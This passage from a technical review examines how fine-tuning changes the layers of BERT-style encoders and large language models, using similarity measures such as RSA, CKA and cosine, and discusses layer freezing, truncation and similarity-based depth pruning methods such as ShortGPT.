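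| XLNet | Bottom six | 93.92 | 85.64 | 90.99 | 89.02 |
| XLNet | Top six | 93.12 | 84.84 | 87.88 | 90.75 |

Freezing the bottom half of the layers barely lowered scores on most tasks and saved more than half of the backpropagation computation. But XLNet's score on QQP fell 1.5 points with the bottom half frozen and did not fall when the top half was frozen instead. Wu and colleagues don't report how much scores varied between runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

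BERT lost at most 1.5 points when its top six layers were frozen during fine-tuning. So although the top layers change most in ordinary fine-tuning, the model can adapt nearly as well by changing only the lower layers. The similarity scores show which layers fine-tuning changed, but changing other layers would often have worked too.

### What stays the same in the upper layers

A low RSA or CKA score in the top layers doesn't indicate what kind of change occurred. In *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) studied how the hidden states of words with different labels move apart. In part-of-speech tagging, for example, nouns form one cluster and verbs another. Zhou and Srikumar measured the distance between every pair of clusters before and after fine-tuning, then computed the correlation between the two lists of distances.

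Zhou and Srikumar measured the distances between labels in each layer of BERT-base before and after fine-tuning. One of their tasks, classifying the function of prepositions, has 40 labels and therefore 780 pairwise distances per layer. On this task and three others, the correlation between the two sets of distances stayed above 0.5 even in the higher layers. They conclude that fine-tuning changes these layers only "slightly" and largely preserves the relative positions of the labels.

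That seems generous, because a correlation of 0.5 means that a straight-line fit from the old distances explains only a quarter of the variance in the new ones. The correlation would also be 1 even if every distance doubled, and it doesn't measure changes within clusters. It is much coarser than RSA on individual tokens, so it doesn't contradict the low scores that the other researchers found in the top layers.

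Fine-tuning for part-of-speech tagging moved the centre of each label's cluster. Projected onto two dimensions, these movements covered a range of about 4 by 6 units at layer 2 and about 25 by 20 at layer 12. In the lower layers, the labels also moved in only a few directions, which does little to separate them.

How well the top layers separate labels depends on the fine-tuning task. Fine-tuning BERT-base on the function of prepositions moved all 40 labels further from their nearest neighbour and raised the accuracy of a small classifier on the final hidden states from 87.75% to 89.58%. Fine-tuning on part-of-speech tagging, which gives all prepositions the same label, moved all 40 closer together and lowered accuracy to 83.24%. The upper layers lost some of the distinctions that tagging didn't need.

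### The same tasks with different pretrained models

The starting model also affects how much the layers change. *Diagnosing Transformers* (Hsu, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2023) compared five encoders of about BERT-base's size on four classification tasks, using 2,907 pathology reports from prostate cancer patients. Two of the models, BERT and Microsoft's TNLR, were pretrained on general text. BioBERT and Clinical BioBERT started from BERT and were pretrained further on biomedical text, while PubMedBERT was pretrained only on abstracts of biomedical articles.

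Hsu and colleagues used RSA to compare the CLS token's hidden states at each layer of the pretrained and tuned models, using 1,000 reports. They built the RSA tables from Euclidean distances, though cosines gave similar results. In general, the change began in the middle layers and grew towards the top. On average, Clinical BioBERT changed least of the five models and TNLR changed most.

Hsu and colleagues attribute this order to how closely each model's pretraining text resembled the reports. This explanation fits Clinical BioBERT, the only one of the five with hospital notes in its pretraining data. It fits PubMedBERT less well, since that model changed about as much as BERT despite its medical training. TNLR also had a different training objective and form of attention, so its larger change may be unrelated to its pretraining text.

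The amount a model changed during fine-tuning predicted its performance poorly. TNLR changed much more than PubMedBERT, but both had an average score of 0.913 after fine-tuning. Clinical BioBERT had the best average score, 0.959.

In the final layer, the first two principal components explained 95% of the variance on average, and most reports clustered by label. The distance between two reports then depends mostly on whether they have the same label. If the pretrained model's CLS states don't already cluster this way, a classifier that learns to group reports by label will have a low RSA score in the final layer. Part of the upper-layer pattern therefore results from using CLS states for the comparison.

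### Why a changed hidden state need not mean changed weights

Merchant and colleagues wanted to learn whether fine-tuning updates the weights in only a few layers, but RSA measures hidden states. A layer's hidden state can change a lot even if its weights stay the same, because its input comes from the layers below.

To separate these effects, write h(l) for the pretrained model's hidden states after layer l and h′(l) for the tuned model's. Let f and f′ be the updates that the next layer computes with its old and new weights. The difference between the models, d(l) = h′(l) − h(l), then grows as follows:

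d(l+1) = d(l) + [f(h′(l)) − f(h(l))] + [f′(h′(l)) − f(h′(l))]

The difference between a layer's pretrained and fine-tuned outputs is the sum of three terms. The first is the difference that the residual connection carries up from below. The second is the response of the old weights to a changed input, and only the third comes from the layer's own new weights. BERT's normalisation complicates the formula but doesn't remove any of these effects. RSA, CKA and cosine similarity all measure the three effects combined, so a low score at layer 10 could come entirely from changes in layers 1 to 9.

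Wu and colleagues froze the weights of BERT's top six layers, so any change in those layers' hidden states had to come from lower in the network.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose the pretrained hidden state has length 1 at every depth, and each tuned layer adds a vector of length 0.1 perpendicular to it. After l layers, the sum of the added vectors has length 0.1·√l if they are perpendicular to one another and 0.1·l if they all point the same way. The cosine between the pretrained and tuned states is 1/√(1 + s²), where s is the length of the sum.

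| Layer | Extra vectors perpendicular to one another | Extra vectors all in the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| 4 | 0.981 | 0.928 |
| 8 | 0.962 | 0.781 |
| 12 | 0.945 | 0.640 |

Every layer contributes equally in this example, yet a plot of the similarity would suggest that fine-tuning had changed mainly the upper layers.

BERT fine-tuned on SQuAD stayed close to the pretrained model through layer 7 and then diverged steeply. Equal contributions from every layer would not produce this pattern, so accumulation probably isn't the whole explanation. Either the upper layers' weights changed more, or those layers amplified a small difference from the lower layers.

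### Gradients and the needs of the task

A common explanation is that the layers nearest the output get the strongest training signal. Training computes a gradient, which indicates how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. The computation runs backwards from the output, and the gradient can shrink along the way. Merchant and colleagues and Hsu and colleagues both mention such vanishing gradients as a possible cause. When a reviewer of their paper made a similar point, Wu and colleagues agreed.

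The difficulty is that a smaller gradient doesn't necessarily lead to a smaller change in the weights. Wu and colleagues trained with Adam, a standard method that sets the size of each step as

step = η · m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the weight's gradients, v is a running average of their squares, and ε is a tiny constant, 10⁻⁸ in this case. If all the gradients in a lower layer are 100 times smaller than those at the top, m and √v both shrink by a factor of 100, and the step stays the same as long as √v is still much larger than ε. With Adam, the steps depend more on how consistent the gradients are from one batch of examples to the next. A lower layer whose gradients keep changing sign will move little because m averages out towards zero.

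Vanishing gradients also can't easily explain the differences between tasks. Merchant and colleagues tuned three BERT models with the same layers, yet in the parsing model the change reached down to layer 4 or 5.

Another possibility is that most tasks need changes only in the upper layers because the lower layers already extract what the task requires. The freezing experiments support this for MNLI, SST-2 and QNLI, where a model with its lower half frozen did as well, or nearly as well, as one with every layer fine-tuned. But fine-tuning could still change lower layers that don't need to change, and some tasks went almost as well with the upper half frozen. XLNet also complicates this explanation, since Wu and colleagues mention unpublished work in which fine-tuning its middle layers brought larger gains.

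All three causes may contribute. To tell them apart, one could give the pretrained and fine-tuned versions of a layer the same input and measure only the third term of the formula above. Zhou and Srikumar acknowledge that their analysis doesn't explain why the upper layers change more, and write that an explanation will require a closer look at the weights.

### Supervised fine-tuning of GPT-style models

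Developers often turn a pretrained language model into an assistant through supervised fine-tuning, which trains it on example answers. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares models before and after this step. In OLMo2-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, CKA stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and then fell to about 0.94 in the final layer. The researchers repeated the comparison with different random seeds to check that the difference came from the tuning.

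The change is again in the upper layers, but only the last few. The paper describes the drop as sharp, but a CKA score of 0.94 is still very high. The drop looks small next to the changes in BERT, though scores from different measures and models aren't directly comparable. CKA may also understate the change if the model has massive activations that stayed the same during fine-tuning.

The pattern is less clear in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026). Li, Sen and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B on sentiment classification, question answering and translation, with two datasets for each task.

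Applying the output head to the hidden state at every depth tests where the tuned models can already produce the right answer. In this test, fine-tuning improved the result mostly in the later layers. However, the test favours those layers, because early hidden states usually give poor answers through the output head both before and after tuning. A substantial change in the early layers could therefore go unnoticed.

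Li and colleagues measured changes in attention with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two versions of an attention head distribute their attention identically and has no upper limit. The size of the change and its distribution over the layers varied by model and task. Average divergences were roughly 7 to 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0 to 1 in Llama-2-7B. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models need less change, although the two models also come from different generations of Llama.

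They then estimated which parts of the tuned models mattered most for each task. For every connection between two parts, they calculated how much worse the output would be if the signal on it came from an input with the key information masked. The 400 most important connections were enough to preserve at least 90% of the performance. These connections were concentrated in particular layers, which were largely different from the layers that had changed most.

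The mismatch makes sense if fine-tuning relies on abilities the model already has. A layer may be essential for translation yet need no adjustment, while another may change a lot with little effect on the output. A plot of change by layer therefore can't show which layers matter most for the tuned model's new task.

### LoRA and reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning all the weights of a large model takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids this by keeping the original weights fixed and training small additional matrices whose output is added to theirs. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) examines using LoRA to turn an 8-billion-parameter Llama model into a reward model, which scores answers by how much people would prefer them. The preference labels used for training came from a weaker model.

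Both CKA and CCA showed the largest changes in the middle and final layers. The paper attributes this to those layers' closeness to the new output head, which explains the changes in the final layers better than those in the middle ones. Training that kept the hidden states closer to the original model's usually reduced the change, but the best reward model was not the one that changed least.

Two studies examined GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that has a model produce several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), the cosine similarity between the hidden states before and after GRPO fell from 0.987 at layer 1 to 0.489 at layer 28. The layer 28 value is equivalent to an angle of about 61 degrees, a much larger change than the CKA scores for OLMo2 suggest.

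In the same study, the researchers also determined a direction in the hidden states meant to separate reasoning from memorisation, once in the model before GRPO and once after. The two directions were very similar in the earliest layers, differed most around layer 15, and became somewhat more alike again towards the top. The hidden states as a whole, by contrast, changed most in the last layer.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes the effect of GRPO as small and gradual. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a hidden state into a limited number of features, each ideally with a recognisable meaning. They tracked the average activation of the same features at 13 points during training. The largest change in any feature was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27. Most of the substantial change occurred in about ten features. Those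 that grew stronger mainly involved formatting and the outward structure of a chain of reasoning.

Scale may explain part of the increase with depth. Hidden states often have larger norms in a language model's later layers, so the same relative change would produce a larger difference in activation there, unless the autoencoders correct for it. The method also uses a fixed set of features, so it could miss any new features that reinforcement learning added.

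In both GRPO studies, change increases with depth, but the studies seem to differ on how large it is. Their different measures may explain much of this difference. A cosine includes every difference between two hidden states, while the feature analysis averages each feature over many inputs, so increases on some inputs can cancel decreases on others.

A model's internal similarity map can't replace these comparisons, because it can stay the same even when every layer changes. If fine-tuning rotated the hidden states of every layer in the same way, for example, the cosine between neighbouring layers would not change. Similar maps before and after training are therefore weak evidence that the layers stayed the same. For LLaDA-8B, the diffusion language model with the dominant channel, *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) plots the cosine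 between neighbouring layers before and after instruction tuning, and the two curves have broadly similar shapes. DREAM's map also remained almost identical to Qwen's after the training objective changed.

### Choosing which layers to tune

If some layers add little, leaving them out of fine-tuning might be more efficient. In *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, Shao, Wang and Fang (2026) propose LIFT, which uses similarity to divide a model into stages and tunes only one of them. They tested it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct.

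The method works as follows:

1. Give the model the same question in two languages and compute the cosine between the two hidden states at each depth. The similarity rises in the early layers and then levels off. The point where the rise starts to slow marks the end of the first stage, in which the model turns language into more abstract representations.
2. Compute the cosine between neighbouring layers. A run of layers above 0.94 counts as idle. The layers before it form the active reasoning stage, and those after it turn the result back into words.
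3. Store the weights of one stage at a time with only 4 bits each, which makes them less precise, and measure accuracy. Then do the opposite and reduce the precision of everything except that stage.
4. Tune the stage with the largest difference between the two accuracies.

High similarity between neighbouring layers identifies only the idle layers. Choosing which stage to tune requires a test of the model's output. Shao and colleagues set the threshold at 0.94 because similarity levelled off at about 0.95, so the threshold is specific to the models and tasks in their study. On some tasks, Qwen2 had no layers above the threshold, so it had no idle stage.

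The baseline for LIFT is labeled "full fine-tuning" but is actually LoRA on all layers. The first three tasks test logical reasoning, and GSM8K contains school math problems. Layer numbers start at 0.

| Model | Task | Before tuning | All layers | Selected layers | Which layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | ProofWriter | 45.67% | 56.12% | 57.67% | 2–19 |
| Llama-3 | FOLIO | 55.39% | 52.08% | 58.21% | 2–19 |
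| Llama-3 | LogicalDeduction | 46.33% | 53.25% | 53.58% | 2–21 |
| Llama-3 | GSM8K | 49.96% | 67.76% | 73.96% | 0–1 |
| Qwen2 | ProofWriter | 48.00% | 53.17% | 53.46% | 3–25 |
| Qwen2 | FOLIO | 34.31% | 44.98% | 44.73% | 3–25 |
| Qwen2 | LogicalDeduction | 50.33% | 53.83% | 57.08% | 3–23 |
| Qwen2 | GSM8K | 78.85% | 74.53% | 75.78% | 3–25 |

LIFT did better than tuning all layers in seven of the eight cases and took 11.4% less time on average. Several of the gains are smaller than the variation between runs, which was often 2 or 3 percentage points on the logic tasks. The clearest improvement was for Llama-3 on GSM8K, where tuning only the first two layers raised accuracy to 73.96%, about 6 points more than tuning all of them. This result strongly suggests that the layers that usually change most are not always the best ones to tune.

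But the test used to select those two layers had a close result. Accuracy was 63.43% when only the first stage kept its full precision and 60.30% when only that stage lost it, a difference of 3.13 points. For the active reasoning stage, the difference was 1.99 points. Each accuracy varied by about 1.5 to 2.5 points between runs, so repeating the test could easily have led to a different choice of stage. The choice was much clearer for LogicalDeduction, where the difference was 4.37 points for the active reasoning stage and negative for all the others.

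Qwen2's accuracy on GSM8K fell with every kind of tuning that Shao and colleagues tried, including LIFT. It was already 78.85% before tuning, and choosing the layers more carefully made the drop smaller but did not prevent it.

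## Two groups of layers in fine-tuned encoders, and removing the top group

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning shows how far each layer has moved, but not how similar the tuned layers are to one another. Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021) found in *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers* that many tuned encoders have a lower and an upper group of similar layers. They then removed layers from the upper group to test whether the models needed them.

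The study covers three fine-tuned encoders. RoBERTa-base has 12 layers and nearly the same design as BERT. ALBERT-large has 24 layers that all use the same weights. In pretraining, both learned mainly by filling in masked words. ELECTRA-base has 12 layers and learned to identify words in a text that a smaller model had replaced.

Eight of the twelve tasks came from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests that includes MNLI, QNLI, QQP and SST-2. The other four were answering yes/no questions, classifying Yelp reviews as positive or negative, and two multiple-choice tests. Because the length of training might affect similarity, every model trained for up to 10,000 steps of four examples each, or at most 40,000 examples. That is about a tenth of MNLI's training set but 16 passes through RTE, a small set of sentence pairs that requires the same kind of judgement.

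### Four similarity maps

Phang and colleagues computed CKA on the CLS token's hidden states, using each task's validation examples. They illustrated the method with four comparisons involving ALBERT tuned on RTE.

| Layers compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Pretrained model with itself | Neighbouring layers are very similar, and similarity fades gradually with distance |
| Tuned model with pretrained model | The tuned model's later layers are unlike any pretrained layer |
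| Tuned model with itself | Roughly the first 10 and the last 14 layers form two groups, with high similarity within each and low similarity between them |
| Two tuned models from different random restarts | The same two groups appear |

(One sentence in the paper describes similarity as high between the groups and low within them, but the abstract and conclusion make clear that this is a slip.)

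The pretrained model has no sharp boundary between layers, so fine-tuning must have created the one in the tuned model. The lower group still resembles the pretrained model, while the upper group has states that the pretrained model doesn't have at any depth. Nearly all the tuned RoBERTa and ALBERT models had the two groups, and the boundary was often sharper in RoBERTa. Phang and colleagues suspect that ALBERT's shared weights make it harder for the state to change abruptly at a single layer.

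The paper attributes the similarity between the two tuned runs to their starting from the same pretrained model. The labels are another possible cause, because two models that sort the same examples into the same classes will have similar CKA tables in their top layers. The paper's maps comparing different pretrained models support this, since the later layers were alike even though those models started from different weights.

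### What a high score in the upper group means

A simplified case shows how much the labels alone could do. Suppose that a task has two equally common labels, and that each upper layer moves the CLS state to one of two points, depending on the label it favours. A single direction then accounts for all the variance. If two layers both divide the examples evenly but disagree on a share e of them, the CKA between them is

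CKA = (1 − 2e)²

Two layers that disagree on 1% of the examples have a CKA of 0.96, and two that disagree on 20% have a CKA of 0.36. Real models may be close to this case, since the final CLS states clustered by label in the encoders that Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned.

A bright block at the top of such a map could therefore mean only that the layers encode the same label. For a classifier, that is a stronger reason to suspect redundancy than a high CKA score usually is. But CKA ignores rotations, so the final layer's output head may still not work on a lower layer. Phang and colleagues expected it to work because residual connections let the upper layers leave the state almost unchanged once a middle layer has solved the task.

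### Removing the top layers after fine-tuning

To test this, they sent the CLS state from each depth straight to an output head, in three versions:

1. The tuned encoder with its old head and no further training.
2. The tuned encoder with a head retrained for that depth.
3. The pretrained encoder, never tuned on the task, with a newly trained head.

For RoBERTa and ALBERT, the old head applied to the later layers did about as well as the retrained head and the full model. RoBERTa scored 96.1 on the Yelp reviews with all its layers and 95.5 without the top four. If the score is accuracy, as is usual for this task, removing a third of the layers increased the number of errors by about 15%. ALBERT could lose a larger share of its layers, but this saves computation and not storage, because its layers all share one set of weights.

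The pretrained encoder did far worse than the tuned one at every depth. Fine-tuning had therefore put information into the middle layers' CLS states that a new head could not extract from the original ones. Fukuhata and Kano (2025) made a similar comparison on BERT-base in *Few Dimensions are Enough*. When they froze the encoder and trained two new layers on top of it, accuracy fell from 83.2% to 54.5% on MNLI and from 94.8% to 78.4% on SST-2.

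BERT seems to need its last layer more than RoBERTa does. Fukuhata and Kano fine-tuned BERT-base normally, then gave the trained classification head only two of the 768 CLS coordinates from a given layer. With the best pairs, layer 11 did about as well as layer 12 on five GLUE tasks, including QQP and SST-2, but much worse on MNLI, QNLI and RTE. On SST-2, performance dropped sharply from layer 10 to layer 9 and again from layer 9 to layer 8. Using only two coordinates is a severe restriction, so performance might have dropped less with the full CLS state.

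### Skipping layers in the middle

Phang and colleagues also skipped every run of consecutive layers in fine-tuned RoBERTa models, again without further training. Skipping any single layer often made little difference, and some models could do without several upper layers. Skipping more than two consecutive middle layers seriously hurt performance on MNLI and RTE, while performance on SST-2 held up until three or four were skipped.

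The first layer was the main exception. Skipping it alone severely damaged performance on several tasks, including STS-B (rating how similar two sentences are in meaning) and CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical). A map of CLS states is a poor guide to this layer. *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) points out that the CLS vector entering it is the same for every example, so centring turns it into zeros. The CKA between the layer's input and output is then near zero whatever the layer does, although strictly the formula divides zero by zero. In the same paper, including or excluding the first layer when choosing which layers of RoBERTa-base to tune changed the average GLUE score by less than 0.2 percentage points. The first layer may thus be essential to the model even though it hardly needs fine-tuning.

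Layers in a group can't necessarily be removed just because they are similar. In the lower group, for example, the CLS representation may change little while the model is still updating the word representations that CLS will use in later layers.

### ELECTRA

ELECTRA did not have the two groups and did not tolerate truncation. On many tasks, its later layers were highly dissimilar up to the second-to-last one, though faint groups appeared on STS-B, Yelp and SST-2. With the old head, it performed extremely badly after almost any number of layers were removed. Even with a retrained head, performance fell quickly after the removal of one or two layers.

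This contrast strengthens the case for the map. If ELECTRA had tolerated truncation just as well, the two groups would not have helped predict which models could lose their top layers. Three encoders are still a small sample, and ELECTRA's map doesn't explain why the model differs. Phang and colleagues speculate that the cause is its pretraining objective, which involves choosing between two options (whether or not a word is original) rather than among the thousands of words that could fill a mask.

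*Are ELECTRA's Sentence Embeddings Beyond Repair?* (Rep, Dukić and Šnajder, 2024) provides a good test of this idea. ELECTRA's pretraining produces a generator, which fills in masked words much like BERT, and a discriminator, which detects the replacements. Most applications use the discriminator. Rep and colleagues cut both models and BERT-base to different depths, averaged the hidden states of all tokens, and fine-tuned the shortened models on STS-B.

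BERT and the generator generally improved with each added layer. The discriminator improved up to layer 9 and then declined sharply. Its correlation with human ratings, on a scale where 100 is perfect, was 11.32 points lower with all 12 layers than with nine. DeBERTaV3, another encoder trained to detect replaced words, also got worse in its top layers.

Three further results point to the pretraining objective:

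- Before any fine-tuning, the discriminator's CKA with BERT at the same depth already fell steeply in the last few layers. The generator's did not.
- When Rep and colleagues started from random weights, all the models behaved alike, which makes the architecture an unlikely cause.
- When they trained the discriminator to fill in masked words before fine-tuning it, the decline in its top layers became smaller.

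This strongly supports the general explanation, but not the specific one about two options versus thousands, because the two objectives also differ in other ways. For example, the discriminator judges every word in a text, while the generator learns only from the masked ones.

Removing the discriminator's top layers also shows how much timing matters. Phang and colleagues removed them after fine-tuning and ruined the model, while Rep and colleagues removed them before fine-tuning and improved it. The two studies used different tasks and output tokens, but Rep and colleagues mention that fine-tuning the full model and then using a lower layer gave unsatisfactory results in their setting too. Fine-tuning a shortened model can teach the remaining layers to complete the task, whereas fine-tuning the full model doesn't push the lower layers to complete it on their own.

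### Removing layers before fine-tuning

Sajjad, Dalvi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effect of Dropping Layers of Pre-trained Transformer Models*, tested this order more broadly. They removed two, four or six layers from the 12-layer versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, then fine-tuned the shortened models on seven GLUE tasks. When they removed four or six layers, taking them from the top worked best. Removing layers from the bottom worked worst for every model.

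On the five tasks with the most stable results (SST-2, MNLI, QNLI, QQP and STS-B), removing the top layers cost the following number of points on average:

| Top layers removed | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | −0.35 (a gain) | 0.43 |
| 4 | 1.08 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 1.93 | 0.90 | 1.40 |

The paper's summary gives losses of 2.91, 0.89 and 1.81 points for removing six layers. Judging by the scores for each task, these averages cover all seven tasks for BERT and XLNet but only the five stable ones for RoBERTa. Over all seven, RoBERTa lost 1.64 points, so its advantage is smaller than it appears in the summary.

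Removing six layers cut the number of parameters by about 40% and halved the running time. The six-layer BERT was at most 1.35 points behind DistilBERT on the five stable tasks, and ahead of it on STS-B. DistilBERT also has six layers, but its developers had to train it separately to imitate the full model.

How many layers a model can lose depends heavily on the task. If performance could drop by at most 1%, BERT could lose seven layers on QQP but only one on QNLI. XLNet could lose nine on QQP, leaving three.

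In one strategy, Sajjad and colleagues computed the cosine between the CLS states before and after each layer and removed the layers with the highest values. In XLNet, a threshold of 0.925 selected layers 9, 10 and 11, and removing them worked well. In BERT, the same threshold selected layers 3, 5, 8 and 9, and the results were poor because two of these were low in the stack. Removing layers from the top without measuring similarity was more reliable. The BERT result is direct evidence that a layer can leave CLS almost unchanged and still matter for the final answer.

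Neighbouring layers also looked like good candidates for removal because they resemble each other. Removing layers 9 and 11 did less damage than removing 11 and 12, but removing six alternate layers was much worse than removing the top six. Removing the two middle layers lowered BERT's score by only 0.97 points but made XLNet drastically worse.

Sajjad and colleagues also tried fine-tuning BERT and XLNet before removing the top six layers, then fine-tuning the remaining layers again. The results were mostly close to those from removing the layers before any fine-tuning. BERT scored 80.85 instead of 81.13 on MNLI, and XLNet scored 83.75 instead of 83.48. The largest difference, 92.25 against 90.02 for BERT on SST-2, probably comes from a misprint, because the same paper twice gives the first figure as 90.25. Whether the shortened model gets any training after the removal therefore matters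 most.

### Redundant for which tokens and tasks?

The upper layers of fine-tuned encoders are similar partly because of the CLS token and the classification task. In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) computed linear CKA over about 44,000 ordinary tokens in pretrained BERT and XLNet. Neighbouring layers were again very similar, but the last two were much less alike than other neighbours. The researchers suspect that the final layer is specialised for the pretraining objective.

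Dalvi and colleagues also looked for layers that were redundant for particular tasks. They trained a linear classifier on each layer and called the layer redundant if its classifier reached 99% of the performance of one that used all the layers together. This tests whether a layer contains enough information for the task, not whether the model would work without that layer. Up to 11 layers of BERT and 10 of XLNet met the threshold for word-level tasks such as tagging parts of speech. Only higher layers met it for classifying sentences, and no single layer of BERT met it for RTE.

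They then looked for the lowest layer at which a classifier could stop and stay within 1% of full performance. The classifier could use the states from that layer and all those below it. The input embeddings count as a layer, which makes 13 in total.

| Type of task | Layers BERT needed | Layers XLNet needed | Speed-up, BERT and XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling words | 5.3 | 2.5 | 2.8 and 6.2 times |
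| Classifying sentences | 11.6 | 8.1 | 1.1 and 1.6 times |

Dalvi and colleagues used pretrained states for the words and fine-tuned CLS states for the sentences, so the difference between the two rows can't be attributed to the tasks alone. The second row does agree with the other evidence on BERT. After fine-tuning, BERT can lose only one or two layers on average within the 1% limit. Sajjad and colleagues could remove an average of 3.8 layers before fine-tuning within the same limit, though on a slightly different set of tasks.

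Much of the redundancy was within layers. Dalvi and colleagues grouped coordinates that rose and fell together and kept one from each group. In BERT, the classifiers did as well with 15% of the coordinates as with all of them. The full model still had to run to produce those coordinates, so the result doesn't mean that 85% of BERT can be removed.

None of this shows whether the top layers of a fine-tuned RoBERTa model are redundant for tokens other than CLS. A sentiment classifier uses only the final CLS state, so fine-tuning does little to keep the final states of the words useful. A tagger or a question-answering model needs those states, and Merchant and colleagues found that BERT needed more layers for parsing than for MNLI. Even among tasks that use CLS, one fine-tuned model may need layers that another can do without.

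### Newer encoders

Nobody appears to have repeated Phang and colleagues' maps and truncation tests on ModernBERT, a 2024 encoder design that handles much longer texts. In the closest truncation study, *Bekko Embedding*, Tateno (2026) shortened a multilingual model of this type from 22 layers to 13 and to 4, then trained the shortened models to find documents that match a query. The 13-layer model scored 57.5 on a multilingual retrieval benchmark and the 4-layer model scored 56.2, so the nine extra layers added only 1.3 points. Keeping the lowest layers and layer 18, whose attention covers the whole text, worked well as an alternative to keeping the final layer. Because the models were trained extensively after the layers were removed, the study is closer to Sajjad and colleagues' experiments than to Phang and colleagues'.

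*A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (Touchent and de la Clergerie, 2026) used CKA to compare ModernBERT models adapted to medical text in two ways. One model was trained to fill in masked words throughout, and the other was trained to predict the next token for a period before switching to masked words. Relative to the variation between random seeds, the two differed most in the lowest eight layers. Freezing those layers during the next-token period eliminated the benefit of the second method, while freezing the middle layers did not. The lower layers of ModernBERT can therefore matter most when it adapts to a new field, but whether its upper layers form a removable group after fine-tuning for classification remains untested.

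## Using similarity to delete layers from large language models

A classifier fine-tuned for one task can often apply its output head to a lower layer's hidden state, but a general language model has to predict text of every kind, and its output head is fitted to the last layer's hidden state. Engineers therefore usually shorten a general model by removing a block of layers from below the top and passing the hidden state from below the gap to the first layer above it. This depth pruning makes the model smaller and faster without special hardware. Two papers from March 2024 made cosine similarity the standard way to choose which layers to remove, and most later methods are attempts to correct its faults.

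### Ranking layers by Block Influence

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, rank layers by how much they turn the hidden states. Their score is called Block Influence (BI):

BI(l) = 1 − mean of cos(h(l−1), h(l))

where h(l−1) and h(l) are a token's hidden states before and after layer l, and the mean runs over all tokens in a sample of text. A layer that leaves every direction unchanged scores 0. The method has four steps:

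1. Run some unlabelled text through the model. Men and colleagues used PG19, a collection of books.
2. Record every token's hidden state before and after each layer.
3. Compute BI for every layer.
4. Delete the layers with the lowest scores, as many as the target size requires.

They tested it on two sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and two of Baichuan 2, a model trained mainly on Chinese text, and did not retrain the shortened models. The table gives scores before and after pruning. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible of four continuations, and in XSum, it writes a one-sentence summary. Layer numbers start at 0.

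| Model | Layers removed | Average of 13 tests | MMLU | HellaSwag | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 21–29 | 47.78 → 41.24 | 45.39 → 43.96 | 71.26 → 53.02 | 19.40 → 0.67 |
| Llama-2-13B | 26–35 | 55.14 → 50.53 | 55.00 → 54.69 | 74.78 → 66.64 | 23.45 → 17.59 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 22–30 | 57.67 → 49.08 | 53.87 → 45.77 | 67.56 → 56.96 | 20.82 → 0.04 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 26–35 | 62.31 → 54.43 | 59.50 → 52.11 | 71.10 → 60.55 | 25.02 → 15.14 |

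(The paper's introduction gives 52.2 as the pruned 13B Llama's MMLU score, which doesn't match its own table.)

BI scores each layer separately, yet in all four models the lowest-scoring layers formed one unbroken run in the upper part of the stack.

### What the shortened models could still do

After layers were deleted, the models had about a quarter fewer parameters and kept 85% to 92% of their average score. Llama-2-7B kept 86%, compared with 80% under LaCo, which merges similar layers, and 73% and 69% under two methods that make every layer narrower.

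These percentages make pruning look less harmful than it is, because some scores were no better than guessing even before pruning. The full Llama-2-7B scored 32.99 on a test with three possible labels and 50.00 on one with two. On MMLU and HellaSwag, guessing earns 25%. Counting only the points above 25%, the pruned Llama-2-7B kept 93% of its MMLU score but 61% of its HellaSwag score.

Deleting layers hurt summarization far more than multiple-choice answering, at least in the two smaller models. Men and colleagues suspect that errors accumulate when a model writes many tokens in a row, and that larger models withstand this better. C3, a Chinese reading test, is multiple-choice, and Llama-2-7B's score on it only dropped from 43.56 to 39.62, although they list it among the generation tasks whose scores fell almost to zero.

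Perplexity shows damage that MMLU misses. Men and colleagues measured both on a version of Llama-2-7B with its weights stored at lower precision:

| Layers left | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8.03 | 43.17 |
| 29 | 9.44 | 42.31 |
| 27 | 11.42 | 43.17 |
| 23 | 40.78 | 43.35 |

With 32 layers, the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 8. With 23 layers, that probability fell to about 1 in 41, but the MMLU score was no lower. An MMLU question only requires the model to rank the correct answer above three others, which it can still do when its predictions of ordinary text are much worse.

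### Deleting the closest span

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, compare hidden states n layers apart and delete everything between them. They use angular distance, which Sun and colleagues later used in their work on the curse of depth:

d = (1/π) · arccos(cos(h(l), h(l+n)))

The procedure is:

1. Choose the number n of layers to delete.
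2. For every starting depth l, measure the angular distance between h(l) and h(l+n), averaged over sample texts.
3. Find the l with the smallest distance.
4. Delete the n layers in between and pass h(l) to the next layer.
5. If necessary, retrain the model briefly. Gromov and colleagues call this healing.

They measure only the last token of each text, because only that token can draw on the whole text. BI instead averages over all tokens.

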